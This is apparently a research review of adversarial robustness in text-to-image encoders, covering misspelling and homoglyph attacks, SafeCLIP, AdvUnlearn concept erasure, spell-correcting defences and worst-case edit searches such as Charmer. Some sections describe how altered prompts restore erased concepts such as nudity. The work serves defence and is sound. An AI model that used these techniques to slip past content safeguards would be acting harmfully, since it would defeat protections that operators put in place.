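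In training, the homoglyph replaced a letter inside a word, but in the test it stood alone between two words. The encoder therefore worked on a placement it had not been trained on. Sample images with the homoglyph inside a word also lost their cultural slant, though details still varied.

Clean image quality hardly changed, with FID rising from 17.05 to 17.22 over 10,000 MS-COCO captions. Struppek and colleagues give no CLIPScore for clean prompts, so a weaker match between images and captions could have gone unnoticed. They also didn't check whether the retrained encoder brings back hidden objects. It probably wouldn't help with "Big Ben", because the list contains no look-alike for "B".

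### A fixed list or a search for the worst edit?

A fixed list covers far fewer changes than LEAF does. The bear caption contains the letter "o" twice, in "show" and "background", so five homoglyphs give ten altered versions to learn. A single edit using only standard keyboard characters can produce nearly 12,000 versions of the same caption. Random sampling soon covers all ten homoglyph versions, so searching for the worst one would be pointless. Harmful edits are rare enough among the 12,000 that Abad Rocamora and colleagues gained a good deal by searching for them.

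The substitutions on the short list also can't turn one English word into another. Replacing the "o" in "cot" with a Greek "ο" gives an odd-looking "cot", not a different word such as "cat". The encoder can therefore learn to ignore the substitutions completely without confusing two different words. LEAF lacks this advantage because its semantic constraint lets through some edits that change the meaning. This difference may partly explain why homoglyph unlearning removed nearly all of the effect it targeted, although the two studies measured success too differently for their results to be compared.

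Characters that are not on the list remain a risk. Nobody has shown that an encoder trained on the Greek "ο" is also robust to the Greek "Α". An attacker who knows the list would choose another letter, and Unicode has nearly 150,000 characters, though only a small share resemble Latin letters.

Some users will also want the sensitivity that the training removes. Struppek and colleagues point out that a character from a user's own script can steer a generator away from its Western defaults. The effect on real words in other scripts is a more serious concern. The Greek name of the Acropolis, Ακρόπολη, contains "ο", one of the five unlearned homoglyphs. The training data left out all texts that already contained any of the five, so the clean term did nothing to preserve how the encoder handles such words. CLIP was trained mostly on English, so it may lose little, but a generator with good multilingual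 abilities could suffer.

The two approaches would be easy to combine. Replacing a letter with a homoglyph counts as one edit, so LEAF could add a table of look-alikes to the characters it samples. Such edits would pass its word check, because a word containing a Cyrillic letter isn't in the English dictionary. The search would then identify which of them do harm.

### Redirecting unsafe prompts

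SafeCLIP, which served as a comparison in the LEAF image tests, is trained on a much larger set of fixed pairs. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) aimed to make CLIP ignore unsuitable content in a prompt and represent only the harmless remainder. They used a language model to write unsafe versions of MS-COCO captions and an image generator to illustrate them. This produced 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption, its unsafe version and an image for each.

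For a safe caption $t$ and its unsafe version $t^*$, two of the training terms are

$$-\text{sim}\bigl(f_\theta(t^*),f_0(t)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad-\text{sim}\bigl(f_\theta(t),f_0(t)\bigr).$$

The first term moves the unsafe caption to the safe caption's original position, and the second keeps the safe caption in place. These are the two parts of the homoglyph loss, with unsafe wording instead of foreign letters. Two further terms do the same with images, one by pulling the unsafe caption towards the safe photograph and the other by keeping safe captions matched with their own photographs. Poppi and colleagues retrained the image encoder in the same way.

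In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new text encoder lowered the share of unsafe images by 86%, from 26.2% to 3.6%, on unsafe captions like those used in training. On 4,703 prompts collected from users of image generators, it lowered the share by 38%, from 35.7% to 22.2%. An encoder trained on fixed pairs evidently learns much more about text that resembles those pairs than about the same subjects in other people's words.

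The loss of quality in clean images followed a similar pattern. Poppi and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, on which they had trained, and from LAION-400M, a large web collection.

| Captions | FID, original → SafeCLIP | CLIPScore (×100), original → SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 14.7 → 15.7 | 26.6 → 25.9 |
| LAION-400M | 20.1 → 21.9 | 27.2 → 26.1 |

Both losses are larger on the web captions, so testing a method only on the kind of text it was trained on will tend to understate its losses.

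SafeCLIP also lowered CLIPScore on clean captions when Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran it in SD-1.5. It lost 0.54 points on MS-COCO and 1.11 on Flickr30k, compared with 0.50 and 0.64 for LEAF. This is the fairest comparison available between two retrained encoders, because the generator, captions and scoring model were the same. The losses were about the same on MS-COCO, even though SafeCLIP had trained on that dataset's captions and LEAF hadn't, but SafeCLIP lost clearly more on Flickr30k.

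In an experiment with a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, the original model ranked the right photograph first for 49.9% of safe captions, and SafeCLIP did so for 48.3%. When Poppi and colleagues left out the terms that compare each embedding directly with a frozen one, the figure dropped to 35.4%. The remaining terms, which match captions with images, were therefore not enough to keep the encoder as good as it had been. Poppi and colleagues removed the redirecting and preserving terms of the direct kind together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

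In a successor, *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) argue that the damage comes from forcing each unsafe concept towards one predetermined safe counterpart, which disrupts the structure that CLIP has learned. Their method redirects each concept to the safe alternative closest in meaning, so the embedding moves less. They report up to 8.0% better accuracy than earlier methods in classification without further training, but this does not show how much of the improvement carries over to generated images. Choosing a target is rarely a problem for misspellings, because the correct spelling is usually obvious.

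### Keeping a removed concept out

Concept erasure retrains an image generator so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, such as nudity or a living painter's style. Altered prompts can often bring the concept back. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which adds adversarial training to prevent this. Each training step searches for a perturbation of the prompt that makes the generator draw the concept again.

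AdvUnlearn tries to keep a subject out of the picture when the prompt changes, whereas LEAF tries to keep it in. AdvUnlearn therefore causes topic drift intentionally. After it removed the tench, a kind of fish, the prompt "baby tench in a pond" produced a human baby in a pond. These results have little bearing on misspellings, but they do show how a drastic change to an encoder affects other prompts.

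Earlier erasure methods mostly changed the UNet. Zhang and colleagues tried the text encoder instead because it has fewer parameters, so training should converge faster, and because other generators with the same encoder could use the result without further training. They also cite a study which found that the components responsible for what a model draws are concentrated in the encoder. Their tests on removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 supported the choice. In the table, "attack success" is the share of attacks that brought the concept back, and "quality term" is an addition to the loss that protects other prompts.

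| Training | Part retrained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| erasure only | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| erasure and adversarial training | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| the same with the quality term | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| erasure only | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| erasure, adversarial training and quality term | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

With the full method, the encoder gives much better protection than the UNet at about the same FID. Erasure alone (fifth row) made the encoder almost immune to attack, but the FID of 59 means that it also ruined the images in general, and a generator in that state will rarely produce a good image of the forbidden content.

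### The quality term

The quality term compares what the UNet does with the new encoder and with the old one. Let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)$ be the noise that the UNet predicts for the noisy grid $x_t$ and prompt $c$ with the encoder in training, and $\epsilon_0$ the same prediction with the original. AdvUnlearn minimises

$$\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\tilde{c})-\epsilon_0(x_t\mid\tilde{c})\rVert_2^2 ,$$

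where $c^*$ is the disturbed prompt that the search found, $\tilde{c}$ is a harmless prompt, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second part. The harmless prompts are 243 phrases of the form "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, and each step uses five of them.

On the UNet, where results with and without the quality term can be compared exactly, the term lowered the FID from 26.48 to 19.88, removing about two-thirds of the damage. But attacks succeeded in 65% of cases instead of 43%, so much of the gain from adversarial training was lost. On the text encoder, the FID fell from 59.10 to 19.34 when Zhang and colleagues added adversarial training and the quality term together. They don't report a run with adversarial training alone. Most of the improvement probably comes from the quality term, since adversarial training made the FID worse on the UNet.

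They don't report a CLIPScore without the term either, but they did vary the term's weight on the text encoder. The original model's CLIPScore is 31.1 on the ×100 scale.

| Weight γ | CLIPScore (×100) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.2 | 13.18% |
| 0.3 (chosen) | 29.0 | 21.13% |
| 0.7 | 30.0 | 36.63% |

At the highest of these weights, the encoder still lost about a point, and attacks succeeded almost three times as often as at the lowest weight.

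The choice of harmless prompts also mattered, since prompts meant to protect clean behaviour can also protect the behaviour that training is supposed to change. A language model had first removed phrases that might lead to nudity. With an unfiltered list of the same size, attack success rose from 21% to 38%, while the clean scores improved only slightly.

Removing narrower concepts reduced image quality less than removing nudity. After the removal of Van Gogh's style, the FID was 16.96 and the CLIPScore 30.8, and only 2% of attacks succeeded. When the removed concept was a church, a garbage truck, a parachute or a tench, the FID was between 17.26 and 18.06 and the CLIPScore between 30.5 and 30.7. Removing nudity is likely to disturb more ordinary captions, because it involves people, clothing and much else that appears in them. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because Zhang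 and colleagues gave the quality term a weight of 0.5 for styles and objects and 0.3 for nudity.

The AdvUnlearn encoder trained against nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was also tested in other generators. In SD-1.5 it worked as well as before, with attack success at 16% and an FID of 19.27, up from 16.86. In DreamShaper and Protogen, two personalised generators, attacks still succeeded in 61% and 43% of cases, and the FID rose by about four points in each. A retrained encoder that works well with one UNet may therefore work less well with related ones. AdvUnlearn trains its encoder through a particular UNet, so the encoder could depend more on that UNet than LEAF's, which is trained without one. LEAF's image tests didn't include any personalised generators.

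### What protects clean prompts, and how well?

| Method | What holds clean behaviour in place | Rise in FID | Fall in CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph unlearning | separate term on the embeddings of clean prompts | 1.0% | not reported |
| SafeCLIP | separate terms on clean embeddings and on their match with images | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh | separate term on the UNet's predictions | 1.6% | 1.0% |
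| AdvUnlearn, nudity | the same, with a lower weight | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| LEAF in SD-1.5 | the original encoder's vectors as targets, no separate term | not measured | 1.6% |

All figures are for MS-COCO captions and are relative to the original encoder in the same study. The studies used different numbers of images and different scoring models, so a difference of one or two percentage points between rows means little.

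The size of the loss seems to depend more on what the encoder has to unlearn than on the safeguard. AdvUnlearn appears twice with the same kind of safeguard, but its loss in FID differs by a factor of ten. Five foreign letters and one painter's style are easy to separate from everything else people ask for. Nudity is harder to separate, and so are misspellings, which can affect any word. Given that difficulty, LEAF's loss of 1.6% without a separate term is fairly small. LEAF was helped by having a caption with the same meaning as its target for each misspelt caption, so training never required it to give up a concept.

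The safeguards also act at different points. A term on embeddings takes little compute, because training needs only the text encoder. But if it covers only the pooled embedding, as LEAF's loss appears to, the token states can shift without being penalized. AdvUnlearn's term covers every token state that the UNet uses, in proportion to its effect on the picture, but it requires running the UNet during training. One step took 79 seconds on a single graphics processor, or about 22 hours for all 1,000 steps, mostly because of the attack search. A much shorter search cut the time per step to 12 seconds but raised attack success from 21% to 29%.

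LEAF could add this quality term, since a few hundred clean captions might be enough to keep the UNet's predictions stable while the search supplies misspellings. SD-1.5 would be the better model to test this on, because SDXL loses so little on clean captions that an improvement would be hard to detect. However, AdvUnlearn's results suggest that a strong quality term would reduce robustness somewhat.

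## Could correcting the prompt or using another encoder do the job?

An ordinary spelling corrector may well be enough for accidental misspellings, and it leaves the image model unchanged. But in text classification, the best-known correctors fail against deliberately chosen edits. An encoder that reads single bytes avoids the odd word fragments that a tokeniser produces, but this alone doesn't make it robust. Some leading open generators now encode prompts with a large language model instead of CLIP, so they cannot use the LEAF encoders.

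### Repairing the text before encoding

If a program turns "griezly" back into "grizzly" before the tokeniser runs, the encoder receives the clean prompt, and the same seed gives the same image as the clean prompt would. LEAF cannot match this, because it only brings the vectors of the two prompts closer together. But if the program picks the wrong word, the generator receives a correctly spelt prompt for something else. For example, "a red bll" could mean a ball, a bell or a bill.

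Unicode normalisation corrects individual characters rather than words. Its NFKC form replaces variants such as full-width letters with their ordinary equivalents, but it doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats that as a separate letter from the Latin one. Replacing such homoglyphs requires a table of look-alike characters, which the Unicode Consortium publishes. If a program applies the table only to words that mix scripts, it preserves a name written entirely in Greek. However, it also misses the lone Greek "Α" that replaced an English article in the DALL-E 2 experiment, unless it compares each word's script with that of the rest of the prompt.

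### A recogniser in front of the model

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) made an early case for correctors in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They placed a small network in front of a text classifier to predict the correct form of every word. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, so swapping inner letters, as in "beuatiful", has no effect. For other errors, it relies on the neighbouring words.

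The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For words outside it, Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks: keep the word as typed, use a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, or replace the word with a neutral one, "a". They tested all three on film reviews that BERT labelled as positive or negative. An attacker could change one or two characters, but only inside words of at least four letters. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

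| Defence | No attack | 1 edit | 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline, an ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| recogniser, keeps unknown words | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| recogniser, consults a second one | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| recogniser, replaces unknown words with "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The most robust version was not the most accurate corrector. With the second recogniser, 6.9% of words came out wrong in a separate test, compared with 10.6% when "a" replaced unknown words. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity, the share of an attacker's misspellings that lead to different outputs:

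$$\text{sensitivity}=\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs for the }n\text{ misspellings of }s}{n}\right].$$

It was 30.3% when the recogniser kept unknown words, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. Fewer distinct outputs give an attacker fewer chances to find a harmful one.

The neutral word would be a poor choice for an image generator, because losing one word may remove a prompt's subject, while a review usually keeps its tone. If the recogniser failed to recognise "bear", it would pass on "a big burly grizzly a", and the corrector would cause topic drift. One of the other fallbacks would suit image prompts better, even though both did slightly worse in the table.

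### Names and intended spellings

The same problem occurs with names in clean text. When BERT judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, replacing unknown words with the neutral word lowered its accuracy on clean sentences from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser had altered correctly spelt names. Keeping unknown words as typed did not lower accuracy on clean sentences, and accuracy after one edit was still 84.5%. The test had only 200 examples, but its results favour a corrector that leaves unknown words unchanged.

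Such a corrector does not change "smurf" or the name of a newly invented character, but it also does not fix misspellings of them. A larger dictionary brings the opposite risk, since a misspelling of one name can be the correct spelling of another. "Ye Olde Shoppe" would probably become "Ye Old Shop".

An image service could reduce these losses by leaving quoted text untouched and showing the user each proposed correction. The user could then reject a change such as "Old Shop" before the generator runs. A robust encoder doesn't offer this check because it reinterprets the prompt by shifting vectors and produces no corrected text to show the user.

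### Giving similar words the same code

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) sorted the 100,000 most frequent words into groups and replaced every word with the code of its group, which avoided guessing the intended word. A misspelling receives the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. If two words can produce the same misspelling, placing them in one group removes the ambiguity.

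Large groups make a classifier robust but blur distinctions, so Jones and colleagues chose the grouping $C$ that roughly maximises

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\text{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C).$$

Stability (Stab) is high when all misspellings of a word map to few codes, and fidelity (Fid) is high when frequent words keep separate codes. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.3.

The attacker could make one edit in every word, keeping the first and last letters. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 variants, but these usually produce only a few sequences of codes. A program can run the classifier on every sequence to prove whether any variant changes the answer. Over six language tasks, accuracy in the proven worst case averaged 71.3%. For BERT with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, accuracy was only 35.3%, even though the attack used a limited search. On clean text, the codes lowered BERT's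 average from 86.2% to 76.1%.

Shared codes would harm image generation more than they harm these tasks. "Bear" and "beer" both become "ber" when an inner letter is missing. The most cautious version of the method must therefore give them the same code, which is excessive invariance by design, and no wording could specify which one to draw. The balanced version can separate frequent words, but it still sacrifices rare ones, which matter a good deal in prompts.

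### What worst-case edits do to these defences

In their 2024 study of Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues argued that both defences succeeded because of the rules imposed on the attacker. The rules forbade editing the same word twice, changing a word's first or last letter, editing words of fewer than four letters, or using anything but lowercase English letters. The researchers attacked BERT on film reviews with and without these rules, making up to ten edits per text. The last two columns give the share of correctly labelled reviews whose label the attack changed.

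| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeds, with rules | Attack succeeds, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| recogniser | 88.5% | 70.3% | 100% |
| shared codes | 83.9% | 1.0% | 100% |

Without the rules, the attack needed 1.28 edits on average to defeat the recogniser, compared with 1.47 when BERT had no defence. Dropping a single rule was often enough for the attack to succeed. Its success rate rose to 99% against the recogniser and 98% against the shared codes when it could use characters other than lowercase letters, and to 99% and 89% when it could change the first letter.

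These results are discouraging, but they don't transfer directly to image prompts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accepted that an edit might destroy one word as long as the review kept its overall meaning. In a prompt, destroying the word "bear" changes the meaning, so the edit is no longer a harmless misspelling. Some of the successful edits are also easy to undo. For example, a program that deletes punctuation inside words turns "g?rass" back into "grass". A modern corrector would also have a vocabulary of far more than 10,000 words.

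Some errors in the captions from the LEAF image tests would be hard for even a better corrector to fix. "Toge,ther" and "8hree" are easy to correct, but "grads" is a correctly spelt word, so a dictionary check would not change it back to "grass". "Scop sign" could come from "stop", "shop" or "scoop", and only the context suggests "stop". An attacker targeting the corrector would search for such cases. The bear caption has nearly 12,000 variants at one edit, so a corrector that gets 99% of them right still leaves the attacker about 120 to try.

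In the earlier table, adversarial training raised accuracy after one edit by only about one point, and Pruthi and colleagues found that it didn't carry over to words the model had not seen attacked. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had much better results when they trained BERT with Charmer's edits. The success rate of single-edit attacks fell from 64% to 20%, though clean accuracy also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%. The two studies generated their training attacks differently and probably used different amounts of text, so the contradiction may come from the training procedure. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' result gives some reason to prefer LEAF's approach over a corrector when someone is deliberately attacking the system, though neither study generated images.

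### Random errors in image generation

For accidental errors, the frequency of damage matters more than the worst case. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, estimate the share of random misspellings that leave a generator's images as good a match as before. For a clean prompt $x$, they define

$$R(x)=\sum_{x'}\Pr(x')\,I(x'),$$

where $\Pr(x')$ is the probability of drawing the misspelt prompt $x'$, and $I(x')$ is 1 if the images still match as well and 0 if they don't.

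Their program answers this in two loops. The inner loop generates images from the clean and the misspelt prompt, compares all of them with the clean text by CLIPScore, and tests whether the second set scores lower. It checks the result up to five times and stops as soon as the answer is clear, which saves many images. The outer loop keeps drawing misspelt prompts until the estimated share, minus a margin of error, exceeds a target such as 80%. After $n$ misspelt prompts, and with confidence $1-\sigma$, the margin is

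$$\varepsilon(\sigma,n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\log(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac{1}{1.8}\log(24/\sigma)}{n}}.$$

Most margins of error assume a sample size fixed in advance, but this one stays valid even if the program stops at the first favourable moment.

However, the published guarantee seems too strong. The underlying theorem requires natural logarithms, and with these, confirming a share of 80% at 95% confidence takes nearly 150 misspelt prompts, even if none of them does any harm. Zhang and colleagues report needing 70 to 100. The derivatives in their appendix suggest they used base-10 logarithms, which would make the margin about a third too small.

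Their counts don't depend on this formula. They altered one word in ten in captions from MS-COCO, using random insertions, deletions, replacements, swaps or neighbouring-key typos. Over 36 captions, with apparently 400 changes each, at least 26% of the changes significantly lowered the scores in SD-1.5. For SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, the figure was 28%. A few percentage points will be false alarms, since the test allows 5% of harmless changes to be flagged as harmful.

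A quarter is more than I would expect from the experiments in which random characters hardly changed the average score. The findings are compatible, because repeated images from one prompt can reveal a small drop that disappears in an average over many prompts. A significant drop also doesn't mean that the subject is missing from the image. However, to preserve meaning, Zhang and colleagues discarded misspelt prompts whose CLIP text embedding was too far from the original. This also removed the typos that confuse CLIP most, so the true share of harmful typos may be higher.

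They then used the method to rank three correctors as defences: Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer. Each generally improved robustness over the 36 captions, and Autocorrect did best. The scores appear only in plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The ranking doesn't cover worst-case edits. It also doesn't include a retrained encoder, so it doesn't show whether Autocorrect or LEAF would help an ordinary user more. Running the same test with the LEAF encoder in SD-1.5 would answer that.

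### Rewriting by a language model

A large language model can use the whole sentence to correct "riding on a waze" to "riding on a wave". It can also handle fused words, missing letters and symbols without a separate rule for each. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 service passes prompts through a language model before generating an image, which may be one reason its scores didn't fall in the comparison of eight models with altered descriptions.

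A language model asked to rewrite a prompt may go beyond correcting errors and add a sunset, drop a detail or replace an unfamiliar name with a familiar one. Instructing it to fix only obvious errors limits this, and the service can also reject any rewrite that changes more than a few characters. Deliberate misspellings, such as a pun on a shop sign, also need protection because the model will tend to correct them.

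An attacker can also target the rewriting step by finding a misspelling that the language model repairs wrongly. Each attempt requires a call to a large model, so the search is slower than one against a small CLIP encoder.

### Encoders that read bytes

ByT5 is a language model that reads text as bytes, one for each unaccented English letter, instead of word pieces. The words "grizzly" and "griezly" are each seven bytes long and differ in only one byte, a similarity that isn't visible in CLIP's tokens.

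The network still has to learn that the two spellings mean the same thing. In the film-review tests of Pruthi and colleagues, one edit cut the accuracy of a small classifier that read only characters from 70.3% to 32.6%, and that of one that read whole words from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word model replaces most misspellings with the same "unknown" symbol, so the attacker can do little more than delete the word. The character model receives a different input for every misspelling, which gives the attacker many more effects to choose from. ByT5 may do better than these 2019 models because it is far larger and has learnt from web text that contains real typos.

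Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, used ByT5 for a different purpose, to make image generators spell correctly when they draw text. They trained five generators on the same images for the same number of steps, each with a different encoder set-up. Two used T5 (a language model that reads word pieces), two used ByT5, and one joined the outputs of the largest T5 and a small ByT5.

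Reading bytes raised the accuracy of drawn text on single-word signs from 75% to 94% for common words and from 47% to 83% for rare ones. But on DrawBench, a set of 200 general prompts, human raters preferred the largest T5 to the pure ByT5 models 60% of the time for how well the image matched the prompt. The ByT5 images more often left out an object or gave it its usual colour instead of the requested one. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because they had not tuned the guidance strength for ByT5 and because ByT5 was trained on about 70 times less English than T5. The joint encoder closed the gap to within the margin of error and was only 4.8% larger than T5 alone.

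One of DrawBench's 11 categories consists of misspelt prompts, so this comparison includes a small test of resistance to typos. However, categories average only about 18 prompts, too few to measure that resistance well. Raters also disliked the pure ByT5 images in most categories other than text, so reading bytes brought no general advantage. A convincing test would give the T5, ByT5 and joint models the same misspelt captions and count the subjects missing from each model's images.

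Drawing words correctly in an image and tolerating misspelt prompts are also different goals. *Glyph-ByT5* (2024) fine-tunes ByT5 on texts paired with images of them, so that its vectors match the letters to be drawn. This training makes "Shoppe" and "Shop" easier to tell apart, whereas LEAF's training moves the vectors of misspelt words closer to those of the correct forms. A generator could use a byte encoder for the words on a sign and a robust encoder for the scene around it, but it would need a network trained to use both outputs, as in the joint model of Liu and colleagues.

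### Language models as encoders

Several generators have partly or fully replaced CLIP with language models. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, combine CLIP with T5. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, open models from 2025, do not include CLIP. Qwen-Image encodes prompts with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, and FLUX.2 uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. HiDream-I1, also from 2025, still has two CLIP encoders alongside T5 and Llama. In systems that mix CLIP with other encoders, a LEAF encoder could replace the CLIP part, but a misspelt prompt would still reach the image network through the other encoders.

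Language models mostly use tokenisers like CLIP's, which split a misspelt word into odd pieces. Large models compensate by learning which letters their tokens contain. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking models to spell words. The largest T5, whose encoder many image generators use, correctly spelled 66% of the most common words. Google's PaLM spelled 84% correctly with 8 billion parameters and 99% with 62 billion. PaLM dates from 2022, and newer models of the same size have probably improved, but the result suggests that an encoder's size affects how well it can recognise a misspelt word.

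A model that generally recognises misspellings can still fail on the worst ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the fast version of Charmer to attack the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three classification tasks. The attack changed 94% to 97% of the model's correct answers, with an average of 1.7 to 2.6 edits. These rates are weak evidence about accidental typos in current models, because Llama 2 is from 2023 and the attack didn't have to preserve the meaning of each word.

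The other evidence is also indirect. In Tran and Rossetto's video searches, an encoder built on a language model was among the least affected by small spelling changes. The CLIPScores of 2024 generators that use T5 barely fell when their prompts were changed without a search for the most damaging edits, although two missing letters changed the subject of one Stable Diffusion 3 image. These results make it plausible that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image cope well with ordinary typos, but they provide little evidence about worst-case edits.

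### Could LEAF train these encoders?

The objective could work with any encoder whose outputs for two prompts can be compared. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it to train only CLIP text encoders, which produce one pooled embedding for each text. A generator such as Qwen-Image reads only token states, which don't correspond one to one between a clean prompt and a misspelt one.

A natural solution would compare what the image network does with them. If $\epsilon(x_t\mid\cdot)$ is the frozen image network's prediction for a noisy image $x_t$, and $f_0$ and $f_\theta$ are the original and retrained encoders as before, the objective would become

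$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{S_i'}\ \bigl\lVert \epsilon\bigl(x_t\mid f_0(S_i)\bigr)-\epsilon\bigl(x_t\mid f_\theta(S_i')\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2^2 ,$$

with the same limits on the misspelt prompt $S_i'$ as in LEAF. This resembles AdvUnlearn's quality term, with misspelt prompts in place of harmless ones.

Computing time is the main obstacle. FLUX.2's text encoder is nearly 200 times as large as that of SD-1.5, which has about 123 million parameters, and LEAF's search evaluates 100 altered texts for every caption. Running the image network for each of them would add far more computing time. The search could instead use a simple comparison, such as the average of the token states, and leave the image network for the final training step. Random edits would make the search unnecessary, and in CLIP they brought about half of the gain in robustness on news texts. Training a small LoRA-type add-on instead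 of all the weights would also need less memory, and a service could switch it off for prompts in which the exact spelling matters.
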